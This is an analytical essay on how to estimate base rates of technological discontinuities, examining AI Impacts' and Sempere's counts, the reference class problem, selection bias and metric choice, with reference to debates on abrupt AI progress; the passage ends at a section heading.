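Sempere replied that he had not smoothed his cases in this way. He had counted radar as a jump even though it was developed step by step during the war, and he noted that it had affected German decisions, because submarines became much less effective once radar was in use. Even if there is no sharp line between continuous and discontinuous progress, he expected the more gradual technologies to end up in his lower categories and the more abrupt ones in his higher ones. He thought the complaint might apply to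 parts of AI Impacts' work, such as its verdict on the printing press.

This answers the charge of smoothing, but a rater without a fixed rule can also make the opposite error and see jumps everywhere. The remedy for both errors is to fix the metric, period, curve and threshold before looking at the data. In the example above, someone who had to name one of the five metrics in advance would again have a 30% chance of finding a jump. AI Impacts did this only partly, using one threshold for every trend but no fixed rule for choosing metrics or judging robustness.

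Nuclear weapons show why it matters to fix the measure in advance. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, compared explosives by their effectiveness relative to TNT. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was thousands of times as effective. The trend looks smoother in explosive power per dollar, on which the early bombs were comparable to conventional ones. But a researcher who had committed to Grace's measure in 1940 would have had to report a jump.

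Elasticity is therefore a correctable fault in how people have counted. But a precise definition may still pick out the wrong thing. If an epidemic doubles every three days, cases grow about a thousandfold in a month, yet this growth doesn't count as a jump under AI Impacts' formula as long as it stays on trend.

The commenter proposed asking instead whether an advance was abrupt for other large groups and for the way they made decisions, such as whether progress in large ships looked continuous to the Aztecs or to Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. This question can give different answers from AI Impacts' formula. The pandemic surprised many governments, though it stayed on its trend. The second transatlantic telegraph cable was a large robust jump in 1866, but it can't have surprised many people in London or New York, because its backers had been trying for years and an earlier cable had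 worked for about a month.

Researchers could count surprises instead of jumps, but they would have to choose whose surprise matters. The same ships were a gradual development for the people who built them and a sudden one for the people who first saw them arrive. Researchers would also need evidence of what each group had expected, which is harder to find than the size of a ship. The commenter's question is closer to what most people want to know, but it is just as open to interpretation unless researchers fix the groups and dates in advance.

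### Bridges may have nothing to do with algorithms

Even a perfectly defined count could be irrelevant. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the 2021 debates between Christiano and Yudkowsky, asked the others to imagine an undiscovered algorithm that could do scientific reasoning about as well as a person without enormous computing power. He asked why ship sizes or bridge lengths should have jumped more often in a universe where that algorithm exists than in one where it doesn't. Yudkowsky strongly agreed, and said he was discussing ships only because he hoped to work out why his opponents thought they mattered.

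Yudkowsky compared his opponents to observers at the dawn of humanity who try to predict what the new species will do by studying other animals. They might measure how high various species fly and calculate how surprising it would be for one to leave the atmosphere. In his view, human intelligence arose in one species and was not part of a larger trend. He said the same of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not.

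The objection has a simple form in probability theory. Evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis as follows:

> new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

If bridges are equally likely to have jumped whether or not the algorithm exists, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds stay the same, no matter how many more bridges we add to the data.

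Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky thought this style of reasoning failed in practice, he should be able to name a future event that it would get wrong, and bet on it. If they disagreed only about advanced AI, Christiano said, neither could claim that the evidence had already refuted the other.

Other participants tried to say what bridges and algorithms have in common. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, said that AI Impacts was in effect asking how often someone finds an idea that greatly improves a technology when people are already investing heavily in it. Bridges and AI need not be alike in any other way. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested that the competitiveness of innovation might affect both bridges and AI. He also gave some support to Bensinger's idea that some worlds may be easier than others to understand and exploit, and would have more breakthroughs of every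 kind.

Carl Shulman, who broadly shared Christiano's view, argued that the record is evidence about the ideas people have already explored. He pointed out that progress on those ideas, including in past computer science, has mostly come from many separate advances by thousands or millions of contributors, not from a few enormous ones.

These replies give reasons why the fraction might not be 1, but they don't show how far from 1 it is. Suppose the world is equally likely to be "easy", where 40% of technologies jump, or "hard", where 10% do. Finding jumps in only four of 50 technologies, which is Sempere's lower figure, would make the hard world about 490,000 times as likely as the easy one. If a new technology follows the same pattern as the old ones, its chance of a jump falls from 25% to 10%.

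But suppose that its chance is 27% in an easy world and 23% in a hard one. The same overwhelming evidence then lowers the estimate only from 25% to 23%, and no larger sample could lower it further. Answering the objection therefore requires a reason to think that the same causes affect the old technologies and the new one.

For a new bridge or engine, that reason is easy to give, because similar firms and engineers work on it under similar constraints. People disagree much more about AI. In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Shah suggested that Yudkowsky sees general intelligence as qualitatively different from what neural networks do. That might make its arrival more like discovering "entirely new physics", as with nuclear weapons. Shah was not convinced, but thought something like this was central to the disagreement.

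Bensinger accepted that a historical technology drawn at random would probably have a low impact. He thought this fact mattered much less once he knew which technology he was considering, and said that even ten thousand examples from outside AI should produce only a "tiny update". He therefore gave such examples some weight, but far less than Christiano does.

Christiano and Yudkowsky then looked for predictions about AI itself, which can be tested without deciding whether bridges resemble algorithms. Christiano said he would be very surprised to see, within a few years, a clever idea worth more than a fourfold increase in computing power. He counted the Transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, as evidence against his view, because he estimated its advantage at about 100 times for translation between English and German and about ten times for English and French. He predicted that such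 gains would shrink as fields grew, and said that a tenfold gain in translation by one leading laboratory over another in the following year would count significantly against him.

### One battery, several base rates

The *reference class problem* is that a single case belongs to many classes in which the same feature has different frequencies. The English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Everything has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was a fifty-year-old man with tuberculosis, whose chance of living to 61 depends on whether he is classed with Englishmen, people of his age or tuberculosis patients.

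Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, state the conditions exactly. A case must belong to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the feature must be more common in one class than in the other. Suppose, for example, that a company announces a new battery chemistry, and a forecaster wants to know how likely it is to cause a big jump. A battery chemistry is a new material and an energy technology, and it may end up in a household product. Sempere did not sort his technologies in this way, but his full table allows it:

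| Class | Members in Sempere's table | Big jumps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy technologies | Batteries, petroleum, nuclear technology, fuel gases, steam engines, internal combustion engines, wind power | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Materials | Aluminium, glass, ceramics, paper, nanotechnology | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Household goods | Furniture, candles, condoms, hearing aids, portable gas stoves | 0 of 5 | 0% |
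| All technologies | The whole table | 12 of 50 | 24% |

The boundaries of each class are also disputable. Adding radio and television to the household goods would make the rate one big jump in seven, or 14%.

Some of the variation is probably luck. If the true rate were 24% everywhere, a group of five technologies would contain no big jump about a quarter of the time. A much larger sample would remove this uncertainty, but if the rates really differed, the forecaster would still have to choose among them.

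The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For the new battery, that might be earlier battery chemistries. Sempere's table names three in its only entry for batteries. The Poggendorff cell gave a higher voltage and a steadier current but was more fragile. The Grove cell was more powerful still, but it was expensive and gave off poisonous fumes. Lithium-ion batteries seemed simply better to him, with a "pretty big jump" in voltage. That would be one jump in three chemistries, but the sample is tiny, and he presumably named these chemistries because they stood out.

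Narrowing the class makes its members more like the new case but leaves fewer of them. In Roth and Tolbert's example, a life insurer wants to know whether a customer called Alice will die within a year. If the insurer counts only people identical to Alice in every way, the class is empty. A forecaster also cannot calculate the rate for energy materials from the separate rates for energy technologies and for materials. Reichenbach recognised this difficulty and advised collecting more cases that belong to both classes.

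Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that we cannot avoid the reference class problem by treating a probability as a person's degree of belief instead of a frequency, as some people try to do. A doctor who forms a degree of belief about one patient must still decide which objective facts ought to constrain it, and that raises the same question of which reference class to use.

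Devanesan draws on a more general argument from Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that gives people real guidance about what to believe. Philosophers had usually treated it as an objection to defining probability as frequency. Hájek's partial solution was to treat all probabilities as conditional. The battery can then have a 29% chance of a jump given that it is an energy technology and a 20% chance given that it is a material, without contradiction. The forecaster still has to decide which probability to act on.

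Hájek's argument applies just as well to weather forecasts and mortality tables, so it can't be a special objection to counting technological jumps. If it were a good reason to ignore Sempere's 24%, it would also be a good reason for life insurers to ignore death rates.

Insurers have the advantage of making many predictions and finding out what happened. Roth and Tolbert show how this helps. Suppose two models fit the data equally well in every class anyone has checked but give very different probabilities for many people. Researchers can treat those people as a new reference class. The outcomes in that class will show that at least one model is wrong, and researchers can correct it and repeat the test. With enough data, two equally well-supported models therefore can't go on disagreeing widely about a large share of the population.

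The same method could work for technologies. If one forecaster expected 20% of a group of technologies to jump and another expected 30%, following about 140 technologies from the group would usually be enough to tell who was closer. Seven energy technologies are far too few. Roth and Tolbert also say that their method does not solve the problem for a single prediction, and the arrival of human-level AI is a single case.

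### When the choice of class matters

The lack of a uniquely correct prior does not mean that there is no information. Sometimes two classes give the same answer. Sempere divided his 50 technologies into broad fields, such as aviation, and narrower ones, such as candle making, and found big jumps in 24% of each. A forecaster who can't decide whether batteries are a broad field or a narrow one therefore doesn't need to. (The two groups did differ on medium jumps, at 29% and 10%.)

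Several classes together can also settle what none of them can settle alone. Roth and Tolbert repeat a puzzle in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only ten pay. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. His chance of having paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class. But nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers if nobody were in both groups. Since only ten people paid, one of them must have been both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred.

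The classes for the new battery can't be combined so neatly, but they still limit what a forecaster can reasonably believe at the start. The share of big jumps is no more than about a third in any of them. Anyone who is 90% confident that the new chemistry will cause a big jump therefore needs evidence about the chemistry itself.

A critic of AI Impacts' approach argued that forecasters should look only for this kind of specific evidence. Early in the twentieth century, someone could have seen how powerful nuclear weapons would be by comparing the mass of uranium with that of its fission products, but not by studying the rate of improvement in conventional explosives. This is a good reason to learn the physics, but it does not make a prior useless.

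Suppose the specific evidence is 100 times as likely if a jump is coming as if it is not. A forecaster who starts at 8% ends up at about 90%, and one who starts at 24% ends up at 97%. If the evidence is only twice as likely, they end up at 15% and 39%. The choice of class therefore matters most when there is little specific evidence, which is also when a forecaster most needs a base rate.

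## The missing population of trends

The trends that AI Impacts' 38 might represent are hard to list, because there is no limit to what a person could measure. AI Impacts mentions the number of live fish in Times Square, and weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery shop to Grace's street around the time her household discovered that the shop's seltzer was the cheapest. It expects such metrics to jump often, but left them out because the jumps would be uninteresting. That is reasonable, but it means that the 32% describes only "interesting" metrics, and people could define "interesting" in many ways.

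### How trends entered the count

Most of the ways AI Impacts received suggestions favoured jumps, and its bounty did so most explicitly. AI Impacts asked for examples of the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B", with supporting figures, and offered nothing for smooth trends. It preferred changes that had taken less than a year and exceeded 20 times the normal annual progress, and it expected to pay about $500 for another example as good as nuclear weapons.

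The researchers had no formal procedure for choosing among the suggestions, but they favoured likely jumps and easily available data. They often started on a metric and then dropped it, and searching for one trend often gave them data on several related ones.

By December 2019 the team had still not finished about fifty suggestions, more than twice the 21 areas in the final count, and these could have changed the answer a great deal. If fifty more areas had been added and one in ten of them had contained a large robust jump, the share of areas with one would have fallen from 43% to 20%. If half of them had, the share would have risen to 48%. The lower figure seems more likely if the team began with the most promising suggestions, but it also began with those that had good data, which may not have been the most promising.

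### Selecting on the outcome

Researchers select on the outcome when they choose cases because the cases seem to show what they are studying. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how this can mislead political scientists. To explain rapid growth in developing countries, scholars had most often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and their unions, and several scholars concluded that such control helps an economy grow.

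Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour, and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Among the East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and the countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly. The pattern that had persuaded people that repression helps growth was therefore absent from the wider sample. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, because other differences between countries might be hiding a real effect.

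A specialist who studied East Asian countries only because she knew them best would still be selecting for fast growth. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. In the same way, researchers who collected records of size and speed because they are easy to find would end up with many jumps, even if they had no interest in jumps.

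Geddes was writing about the causes of an outcome, not its frequency. For studying causes, AI Impacts did better than the scholars she criticised, because it could compare the 12 trends that had a large robust jump with 26 that didn't. Geddes gives some credit to a similar design in Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which compares France, Russia and China, which had revolutions, with countries such as Japan and Prussia, which didn't. Such comparisons can help explain revolutions, but we can't use them to estimate what share of countries have one, because Skocpol chose how many of each to include.

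Case-control studies, a standard design in epidemiology, have the same limitation. In a study of a rare eye cancer, for example, investigators might recruit 100 patients with the cancer and 200 people without it, and compare their past exposure to a suspected cause. A third of the participants would have the cancer, but only because the investigators chose those numbers. *Case-control studies*, an article on the method, says that the design therefore provides no information about how common a disease is. The textbook chapter *3.3 case control studies* explains that investigators can still obtain a valid risk ratio, which measures how much an exposure raises the risk, even though the ratio of healthy to sick participants means nothing.

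AI Impacts' data might therefore be better at showing which trends jump than how many do, but only if the search was equally good at finding jumps of every kind. Grace describes a hypothetical case in which two types of trend jump equally often, but people can spot the jumps more easily in one of them. Most of the trends they suggest from that type will have jumps, while many they suggest from the other won't, so the first type will look jumpier than it is. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later discussion of selection bias in case studies, considers why researchers should worry about such problems even if they don't care whether their findings apply more widely.

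### How large a correction

We can easily calculate how much selection changes a percentage if we know how strong the selection was. For example, if 90 of 1,000 trends contain a jump, and a collector picks one in ten of those and one in fifty of the others, the collection will have 9 trends with jumps and about 18 without. About a third of the collection then has a jump, compared with 9% of all trends.

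In general, let *f* be the share of jumps in the collection, and let *s* be how many times as likely the collector was to pick a trend with a jump as one without. Then

> true share = f ÷ (f + s × (1 − f))

In the example, *s* is 5. For AI Impacts' 32%, the formula gives:

| How many times as likely a trend with a jump was to enter the count (*s*) | True share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 9% |
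| 10 | 4% |
| 20 | 2% |

(This *s* is not quite the same as over-selection. When *s* is 5, jumps are 3.7 times as common among the chosen trends as among all trends.)

The table assumes that AI Impacts recognised every trend with a jump. If it recognised only half of them, an *s* of 5 would give a true share of about 25% instead of 9%.

Nobody knows the value of *s*. Sempere's list of 50 technologies offers an indirect check, since an *s* of about 5 would reconcile AI Impacts' 32% with his 8%. But the eight technologies that both studies examined are consistent with a true share anywhere from 2% to 20%, which corresponds to values of *s* from about 23 down to 2. Sempere also counted whole technologies instead of single metrics, and his 8% assumes a pass rate very close to AI Impacts' own. The check therefore shows that 5 is plausible but rules out few other values.

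There may be no single value to find. An image search for abrupt graphs should favour jumps very strongly, while a friend who suggests a famous invention may hardly favour them at all, given Grace's impression that fame and jumps are only loosely connected. A trend that the team added because it was in the same dataset as another might be close to a random choice.

A record of how each trend entered the count would help separate these effects. For example, suppose that AI Impacts had sought out 23 of its 38 trends and come across the other 15 for unrelated reasons, and that 10 of the first group and 2 of the second had jumps. The odds of a jump would be 10 to 13 in the first group and 2 to 13 in the second, so *s* would be 5. The second group would also give its own estimate, 13%, which would need no correction. These numbers are invented, but the researchers may still be able to reconstruct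 the real ones from their notes.

### What counts as one case

Counting trends also requires a rule for what counts as a separate trend, since anyone can create many similar ones. AI Impacts tried to limit this by leaving out contrived variants. For example, after finding a jump in explosive power per gram, it would not also count explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb. But it did keep several groups of trends that overlap heavily.

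Columbus's second voyage to America, in 1493, appears three times in the full list of discontinuities, because the same ships set the records for carrying passengers, messages and military payloads across the Atlantic. The Empire State Building appears four times, once in each height trend. The three Atlantic trends and four height trends are only seven of the 38 trends, but they contain 41 of the 88 discontinuities.

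Besides repeated events, the choice of trends affects the count. Four of the ten events behind the large robust jumps come from the three Atlantic trends: two telegraph cables, an aeroplane and a missile. These are different inventions, but none could set a record until it could cross the whole ocean. A set with fewer ocean-crossing trends would contain fewer jumps of this type.

The headline figure changes considerably with the way these groups are treated:

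| Way of counting | With a large robust jump | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 12 | 38 | 32% |
| Areas, as AI Impacts divides them | 9 | 21 | 43% |
| Areas, with the three Atlantic ones merged | 7 | 19 | 37% |
| Trends, leaving out Atlantic speeds | 9 | 35 | 26% |
| Trends, leaving out Atlantic speeds and heights | 6 | 31 | 19% |

Leaving out two subjects reduces the share from 32% to 19%. Adding more measures of one subject can change the share just as much. Particle accelerators have improved smoothly on all three measures that AI Impacts checked, and ten more measures like them would lower the share to 25%. Ten more measures of Atlantic crossings that showed the same jumps would raise it to 46%.

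Because of the overlap, the 38 trends also provide less evidence than 38 separate ones would. If they were independent and chosen at random, 12 out of 38 would be compatible with a true share of about 19% to 47%. The number of separate subjects is closer to 19, and 7 out of 19 would be compatible with a true share of about 19% to 59%.

The chance of finding a big jump also depends on how broadly each case is defined. A field such as robotics contains many technologies, and any of them might jump. If each narrow technology had a 24% chance of a big jump, and each broad field contained five independent technologies, then about 75% of broad fields should contain at least one big jump.

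Sempere's comparison of broad and narrow technologies does not show this. He judged breadth by whether a technology had more than one broad subcategory and by his own intuition, and his percentages imply 21 broad fields and 29 narrower technologies:

| Largest jump | Broad fields | Narrower technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 24% | 24% |
| Medium | 29% | 10% |
| Small | 14% | 28% |
| None | 33% | 38% |

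If a field's breadth made no difference, chance alone would produce an excess of medium jumps this large or larger in the broad fields about one time in ten.

Sempere suggested why big jumps might not accumulate in broad fields. A large improvement in one part of a field may improve the whole only slightly, and it may be easier to make candles 1% better than to make aviation 1% better. Broad fields may also attract more talent and money. Grace had a similar intuition that top speed should rise more jerkily for Volkswagens than for cars, and more jerkily for cars than for transport in general.

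With only five big jumps in 21 broad fields, the true rate for such fields could be from about 11% to 45%. That whole range is well below 75%, so broad fields do not seem to accumulate big jumps from their parts as we would expect from simple arithmetic. They could still have big jumps twice as often as narrow technologies.

### The mix of metrics

Even if every trend were a separate case, the share would depend on which kinds of metric the researchers included. The table below breaks down all 38 trends by AI Impacts' categories. It includes large discontinuities that were not robust, so the overall share is 39% instead of 32%.

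| Kind of metric | Example | Trends | With any discontinuity | With a large one | Share with a large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 13 | 11 | 69% |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 | 38% |
| Product performance proxy | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Rarer kinds | Deaths from syphilis | 8 | 1 | 1 | 13% |
| All | | 38 | 20 | 15 | 39% |

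Grace saw the large number of jumpy product features as some evidence that the team had succeeded in aiming at jumpy metrics. She also offered the more innocent explanation that product features are easy to measure, so researchers tend to look at them and can detect their jumps. Either way, a different mix of metrics would have produced a different total.

If each of the four groups made up a quarter of the trends, the share with a large jump would be 30%. If half the trends were performance proxies, and the other three groups shared the rest equally, it would be

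> ½ × 0% + ⅙ × 69% + ⅙ × 38% + ⅙ × 13% ≈ 20%

The 20% is fragile because it relies on six performance proxies. None of the six had a jump, but that is compatible with a true rate as high as 39% for metrics of that kind, and using that rate would bring the total back to about 39%. The 69% also comes mostly from three subjects, since nine of the 11 product features with a large jump are heights, Atlantic speeds or ship sizes. Changing the weights does not correct for this.

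The best mix depends on what a forecaster wants to know. Someone planning for the next record-breaking bridge should care about product features, while someone studying how suddenly technology changes people's lives would give more weight to performance and overall value. AI Impacts has very little evidence about overall value, because only three of its 38 metrics are meant to measure it. None of the three jumped, but Grace noted that these trends were particularly hard to measure and that the team was more likely to have missed jumps in them.

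### Lists that researchers compiled for other purposes

Sempere took his technologies from Wikipedia rather than searching for jumps. Researchers who forecast technological progress have compiled other lists, some of which include measurements.

The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database records the costs and production volumes of various products. Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues used such records for 62 technologies to compare several rules for forecasting costs in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They had no reason to prefer technologies with jumps. Farmer and François Lafond explain in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) that the data came from a literature search and that the main criterion for including a technology was data availability.

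Choosing trends by whether data are available is much better than choosing them because a jump is suspected, but it still leaves a lot out. A product has a long record of costs only if firms kept making it and somebody wrote the costs down. That excludes inventions that failed early and one-off achievements such as the pyramids. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and kept only the 53 that had clearly improved. This made sense for studying rates of improvement, but it would bias a base rate of jumps. If eight of the 53 had jumped and none of the other 13 had, the share would be 15% of the 53 but 12% of all 66.

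*Quantitative Empirical Trends in Technical Performance* (2016), by MIT's Christopher Magee and three co-authors, covers 28 technological domains, each a group of devices that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Its data measure technical performance, so they are closer to AI Impacts' trends than cost records are. But the paper covers only domains for which researchers could assemble good data, so they are not a random sample.

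Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee later came closer to a full list in *Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies* (2021), which divides almost all American patents into 1,757 domains. They estimated each domain's rate of improvement from patterns in its patents, so most domains have no measured record that could show a jump. For sampling, the list still has two advantages over Wikipedia's. It includes obscure technologies that nobody has written a history of, and it includes domains whether or not they improved suddenly.

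Patents have their own gaps. Governments keep some military inventions secret, and many achievements in AI Impacts' count, such as the height of a pyramid or the speed of Columbus's ships, have little to do with patents. A large jump may also lead to many new patents and cause classifiers to create a separate domain for the new method. A base rate from this list would apply to modern, patentable technology, which is a narrower population than "technological trends" but one that people can describe.

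### What a random draw would need

Geddes advised testing a theory on all the cases to which it should apply, or on a random sample of them if there are too many to examine. In her own test, she started with every developing country for which the World Bank had data, added Taiwan, and listed her exclusions with a reason for each. For example, she left out countries with fewer than a million inhabitants and those that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. A study of technological jumps could do the same with patent domains and exclude trivial metrics by a written rule instead of case by case.

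The researchers would then draw domains with a random number generator and publish the list before looking for any data. Each domain should count once, however many of its metrics they measure. If 10 of 100 domains had a large robust jump, the true share would probably be between about 6% and 17%, a range narrow enough to rule out Sempere's 24%.

Missing data would be the main difficulty. A random draw would probably include more technologies without usable figures than AI Impacts' suggestions did. Suppose 40 of the 100 domains had no usable records and 6 of the other 60 had jumped. The researchers could report a rate of 10%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the missing domains had jumped, to 46%, if all of them had. Replacing the missing domains with better-documented ones would bring back selection by availability, so the researchers would have to report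 them as missing and try hard to find data for at least some of them.

Sempere's quick reading could reduce the work. The researchers could draw 200 domains, read briefly about each and divide them into likely and unlikely candidates for a jump. They would then measure a random sample from each group. For example, if 24% of the domains were likely candidates, and 10 of the 30 measured had a large robust jump, the likely group would contribute 8 percentage points to the total. If 1 of the 25 unlikely candidates measured had one, the unlikely group would add 3 points, for a total of 11%.

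Sempere's calculation assumed that this last contribution was zero. Testing that assumption would require measuring technologies that seem to have no jump, which AI Impacts' bounty gave people no reason to suggest. The 55 measurements in this example are about 50% more than AI Impacts made between 2015 and 2020, when it could choose trends with easily available data.

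## Choosing the metric after seeing the jump

Even if researchers picked technologies at random, they would still have to decide what to measure about each one. If they choose among several metrics after seeing the data, the result may depend on their choice as much as on the technology.

### How honest researchers find things that aren't there

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called the many decisions left open in a study "researcher degrees of freedom". To show how misleading these can be, they set out to find evidence for an impossible effect. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and then asked for their dates of birth. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that those who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference.

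A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. That 5% limit holds only for a single test chosen beforehand. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 studies with no real effect. A researcher who collected two related measures, and tested each one and their average, got a false positive 9.5% of the time. The rate rose to 61% if the researcher could also add more participants, adjust for gender and drop one of three groups.

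Simmons and colleagues did not attribute researchers' choice of favorable analyses to dishonesty. Data analysis involves many ambiguous decisions, and people who hope for a result tend to find good reasons for the decisions that produce it. In about 30 psychology articles, Simmons and colleagues found many different rules for discarding answers that came too fast or too slowly, and a researcher could have justified any of them.

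A researcher can have this problem even after running only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics problem depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher sees one of these patterns and tests only that one. But with different data the researcher would have run a different test, so the real chance of a false positive is well above 5%.

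AI Impacts' search for jumps involved similar choices. The team thought penicillin might have caused a jump in something, so it looked at syphilis cases, syphilis deaths, the effectiveness of treatment and the total burden of treatment, including its expense and unpleasantness. For the printing press, it looked at the price of books and then at the number produced. If the first metric had shown a clear jump in each case, the team might not have looked at the others. But Grace reported the failures, so this is much less of a problem than it would be if readers saw only the successes.

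### One gin, eight metrics

AI Impacts lists eight metrics that a new cotton gin might improve:

- cotton cleaned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions
- cotton cleaned per day by users
- cotton cleaned per worker per day
- the same, adjusted for the quality of the cotton and the workers
- the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton
- injuries to workers
- the number of gins in use
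- the value of cotton

Even these are not fully specific, because a researcher would also have to say where the figures come from. AI Impacts gives the example of any source its team could find in one day of searching online.

Suppose each metric had a 5% chance of showing a jump, and the eight were independent. The chance of a jump in at least one would be

> 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

The metrics are not really independent, because a gin that cleans more cotton per day will usually clean more per worker too. Correlation lowers the figure:

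| How the eight metrics behave | Chance that at least one jumps |
|---|---|
| All independent | 34% |
| The four measures of output always jump together | 23% |
| All eight always jump together | 5% |

Weaker correlation may help less than one would expect. Two independent tests would give a false positive 9.75% of the time, hardly more than the 9.5% in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, where the two measures had a correlation of 0.5. (Their figure includes the extra test on the average.)

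Extra metrics inflate the share of technologies with a jump, but not necessarily the share of trends. If researchers measure all eight metrics and report them as eight trends, they should still find jumps in about 5% of trends. The 34% is the share of *technologies* with a jump in at least one metric. AI Impacts' headline figure is a share of trends, so extra metrics don't bias it as long as the team includes those that showed no jump. Sempere counted technologies and did not name a metric for each. His 24% is about what we would expect if every technology had five independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a big jump.

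AI Impacts examined the cotton gin on two of the eight metrics. Its best guess was that Whitney's gin made a moderate jump in cotton cleaned per worker per day, though the early data are doubtful. It could not tell whether the gin made a jump on the second metric, the cost of producing a given value of cotton. A count that used the first metric would have one more jump than a count that used the second.

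### Jumps that depend on the metric

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was one of the largest jumps in the investigation, at 2,085 years. AI Impacts measured this jump using the speed of a 140-character message, a length it chose "somewhat arbitrarily" (*Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*).

The cable took about 16 hours to transmit Queen Victoria's 98-word message, while the fastest ships needed about nine days to cross. At that rate, 140 characters, or roughly 25 words, would have taken four hours. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, as Grace points out. That threshold depends on which message we use to measure the cable's speed. President Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). At his rate, a ship would have been faster for messages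 of more than about 3,400 words. In either case, a researcher tracking how fast a 5,000-word report could cross would have found no jump in 1858.

AI Impacts also expected that restricting the metric to the Atlantic would make a jump more likely. The restriction excludes land-only ways of sending messages, such as chains of signalling towers, which might have filled some of the gap between ships and cables.

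Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per kilogram. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also compares what the energy cost, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear weapons, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear weapons, including development | $111,000 |

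The first nuclear weapons may not have been more cost-effective than older explosives. The comparison is rough, because the prices of the older explosives don't include the rest of the bomb, and AI Impacts did not have enough earlier prices to draw a trend. But an enormous jump in cost-effectiveness seems unlikely.

In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) guessed that progress generally gets smoother as metrics come closer to what people care about, but noted that nuclear weapons might be an exception. One plane could carry a nuclear bomb, whereas delivering the same explosive power in small bombs took many planes and crews, which seem to have cost much more than the bombs themselves. The cost of *delivering* an explosion might therefore have fallen abruptly, even though the cost of the explosive did not.

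The leap in energy per kilogram was real, and new data will not remove it. In this it differs from the psychology finding that hearing a Beatles song made people younger, which was false and would probably not appear in a new sample of students. Gelman and Loken accept that having many possible comparisons matters much less when the differences are large and the measurements are good. For the telegraph and the bomb, the remaining doubt is whether the metric that jumped is the one we should care about.

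### Who decides which metrics are natural

AI Impacts tried to exclude metrics built to contain a jump, such as seltzer deliveries to Grace's street, and at one stage described jumps as rare on "natural and desirable metrics". That standard removes the silly cases, but it doesn't settle whether a short message is a more natural choice than a long one. The researchers decide that themselves, often already knowing which choice would produce a jump.

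A metric is less suspect if people were following it before the event. The Blue Riband, the title for the fastest liner, shows that people cared about the speed of Atlantic crossings long before 1919, which is evidence that Grace did not choose this metric to make the aeroplane's jump look large.

Rohin Shah's comments on Sempere's 12 big jumps show how much a count can depend on such judgements. For each one, he asked what had jumped and whether anyone had been trying to improve it:

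| Shah's response | Technologies |
|---|---|
| The jump starts from zero, or close to it | Aviation, nuclear technology, spaceflight, polymerase chain reaction |
| Few people had been trying to improve the metric | Petroleum, automobiles |
| Fast progress came from more effort or a stream of innovations | Radar, radio |
| The benefits came only with later work | Transistor |
| A relevant jump, or probably one | Printing, rockets, aluminium |

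Shah expected petroleum use to jump because use rises suddenly whenever a better product replaces a worse one. Use does not measure how well the product works. For automobiles, he assumed the metric was production speed, which few people could have spent long improving when cars had only just become commercially viable.

He asked what metric Sempere had in mind for the MOSFET, since it was worse than older transistors at first. Another commenter proposed computations per dollar, citing data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2007. On that metric, progress continued at practically the same rate around 1959, when the MOSFET appeared. Sempere had been thinking of how small the transistors could become, and the MOSFET could be a big jump on that metric without being one in the cost of computing.

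Keeping only the last row of the table would lower Sempere's share from 24% to 6%. Shah accepted 24% as the frequency of big jumps of any kind and did not propose replacing it with 6%. He was asking which of the jumps resembled the one that people fear from AI. A different forecaster might well include nuclear weapons, which Shah agreed had a huge effect on things people cared about.

### Jumps from zero

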